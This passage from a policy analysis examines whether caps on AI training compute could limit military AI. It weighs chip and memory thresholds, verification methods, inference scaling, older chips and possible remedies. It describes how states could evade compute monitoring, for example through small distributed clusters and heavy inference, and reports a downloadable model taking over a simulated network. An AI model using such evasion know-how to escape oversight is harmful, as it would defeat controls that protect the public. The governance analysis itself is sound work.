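| 305 of Groq's 14 nm chips, running a 70B model | 362% | 5% |
| 10,000 V100s | 79 times | 125 times |

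Clusters over the limit could still run existing models, since Scher and colleagues list "running old models" as a permitted use. Registration would matter to an army mainly because of the inspectors. If inspectors couldn't be confident that a registered cluster was complying, its owner would have to switch it off. The draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreigners less physical access, but an army might still prefer to keep secret work off registered clusters.

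One criticism of the 16-chip limit is that it is too strict, and that 64 chips would still be safe. The largest training runs in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 2,000 years at half their 16-bit peak. Scher and colleagues start from a lower danger level, 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in two years using 8-bit arithmetic. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued, three years from now 16 H100s could do what would take 432 today. They suggest that the limit might have to fall to eight chips.

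The criticism is stronger for old chips. The V100 has no fast 8-bit arithmetic, and 128 V100s running at 30% of their peak would need more than six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Measured only against the goal of preventing dangerous training, the draft is stricter with V100s than with H100s.

Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Old chips draw more power for the same useful work, so they are easier to notice. But at their rated power, 10,000 V100s use only as much electricity as about 4,300 H100s, and 58 V100s use only 17 kilowatts, not counting their servers.

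### What the verification reports leave out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. It deliberately leaves out smaller uses, partly because inspections can expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. Within that scope, it describes six ways to check compliance: security features on the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power draw, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

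Inspectors could in principle add some of the external devices to existing chips, including V100s. However, Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Hardly any of the V100 jobs in this and earlier chapters would use thousands of chips for months.

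By contrast, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that small data centres would also need monitoring, because they expect developers to become able to train one model across many sites with little loss of efficiency. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only "limited" verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, because weapons move around and armed forces keep them secret. The Jetson computers in Russian drones would be among the hardest cases.

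### When inference replaces training

Running a model for longer can partly make up for training it less. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb: multiplying inference computing by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training by five. In powers of ten:

> effective training compute ≈ training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

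A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference compute might therefore perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. The first would be below the EU's threshold and the second far above it.

Ord notes that many methods stop improving answers beyond a certain amount of inference, and that raising that limit takes research. The gains from more inference are largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Of the military uses, cyber operations fit that description best.

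An army with old chips could answer only a limited number of questions a day if each answer took far more tokens than usual. At the reported rate for long answers, 10,000 V100s could write about 57 million ordinary 300-token replies a day, but only about 5,700 if each reply took 10,000 times as many tokens. That might be enough for planning cyberattacks but would be far too few for sorting intercepted communications.

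Heavy inference therefore makes training-compute thresholds less effective and puts anyone using old chips at a greater disadvantage. Ord points out that heavy inference also lowers the value of stolen and open-weight models, because whoever has the model must still pay to run it. Control over chips would then matter more than control over training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* similarly argues that American export controls focus on China's ability to train models even though inference is becoming more important.

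Inspectors may also find it harder to tell training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifying a chip's work depends on the two having different patterns of activity. Reinforcement learning, which mixes them, already blurs the difference.

### Possible remedies

MIRI's memory limit was a response to secret training across many small sites, but memory is also a better guide than arithmetic to how large a model a cluster can run. Each measure misses some chip designs. Groq's chips far exceed the arithmetic limit but count for very little toward the memory limit, while V100s reach the memory limit first. The main drawback of counting memory is that inspectors would have to find more and smaller clusters. If the aim is to limit military AI, the main objection is that counting a cluster doesn't restrict what its operators do with existing models.

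**Limiting the number of chips** would restrict inference directly. The draft lets the coalition's governing council cap annual production of AI chips, and a complete ban on new ones is also discussed. These limits would burden hospitals, businesses and everyone else who uses AI for permitted work.

Older-generation chips make a limit on training compute harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would begin by monitoring high-bandwidth memory, advanced logic factories, packaging and the most advanced lithography machines. Dongfang Suanxin's 14 nm processor uses no high-bandwidth memory, and a 14 nm process doesn't need the most advanced lithography machines. To cover chips like this one, inspectors would have to watch many more factories, most of which make chips for cars and appliances.

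Existing chips are another difficulty. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped more than 3 million data-centre processors in 2023, and expect owners to retire many of them after about three years. Under the draft, owners must treat retired AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and can't resell parts from them without permission. That would close much of the second-hand market that supplied the DumpsterCluster, but it wouldn't recover cards already in small unregistered groups.

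**Monitoring inference.** Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and found commercial technology in production for 15, but rated none adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Companies can screen their customers' requests, but an army that runs its own copy of a model on its own chips has no outside provider screening its requests. Most of the ratings are one researcher's. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

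The main objection to controlling inference is that it is intrusive, because checking individual requests can reveal private conversations or military plans. Scher and colleagues say that controls on inference would need "more invasive measures" than their draft contains, and would become necessary if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when used. Ord adds that a threshold that counted inference would regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself, and a regulator can't know in advance how people will use it.

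Inference-only chips, which can run models but can't train them, would let countries keep using AI while inspectors worried less about secret training. Scher and Thiergart rate them as moderately feasible, with one to four years of development. Their main reservation is that somebody might adapt some of these chips for training. States would also have to replace or monitor the general-purpose chips they already own.

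This remedy could be counterproductive for limiting military AI. Most of the uses in earlier chapters are inference, and a chip built only for inference may run it faster, as Groq's 14 nm processor showed. An agreement that encouraged such chips could improve the hardware available for targeting and cyber operations.

**Protecting model parameters.** If a new model never leaves a well-guarded data centre, inspectors can monitor its use there, which Scher and Thiergart consider promising. According to the RAND report described in the last chapter, protection against the most capable states is likely to take years. The approach would also end open releases of the strongest models, which many companies and researchers rely on. Its biggest weakness is that it can't restrict Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 or any other model that people have already downloaded.

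### Two ways to read the gap

A cap on training compute would fail as a limit on military AI, because an army could keep using its image detectors, translation, intercept sorting and planning aids, and could fine-tune all of them. Even MIRI's much stricter draft permits these uses. A government that presented a cap as arms control for AI would be promising limits the cap can't provide.

If an agreement aims to prevent more capable systems, its designers have accepted this gap as a drawback. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". An army that translates documents with a 2026 model does not bring superintelligence closer, though the model may help the army kill people. Shavit likewise directs enforcement at the creation of the most dangerous models and leaves later misuse to other laws.

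The second reading fits the proposals' own descriptions, and leaving current military uses alone could make an agreement easier to negotiate, since no army would have to give up systems it already depends on. But this argument holds only while existing models are safe enough to leave in use. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds using mid-2025 models and methods. Since then, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has taken over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If a later open-weight model that could do this reliably against real defences were released before a cap on training took effect, the cap would be too late to prevent it.
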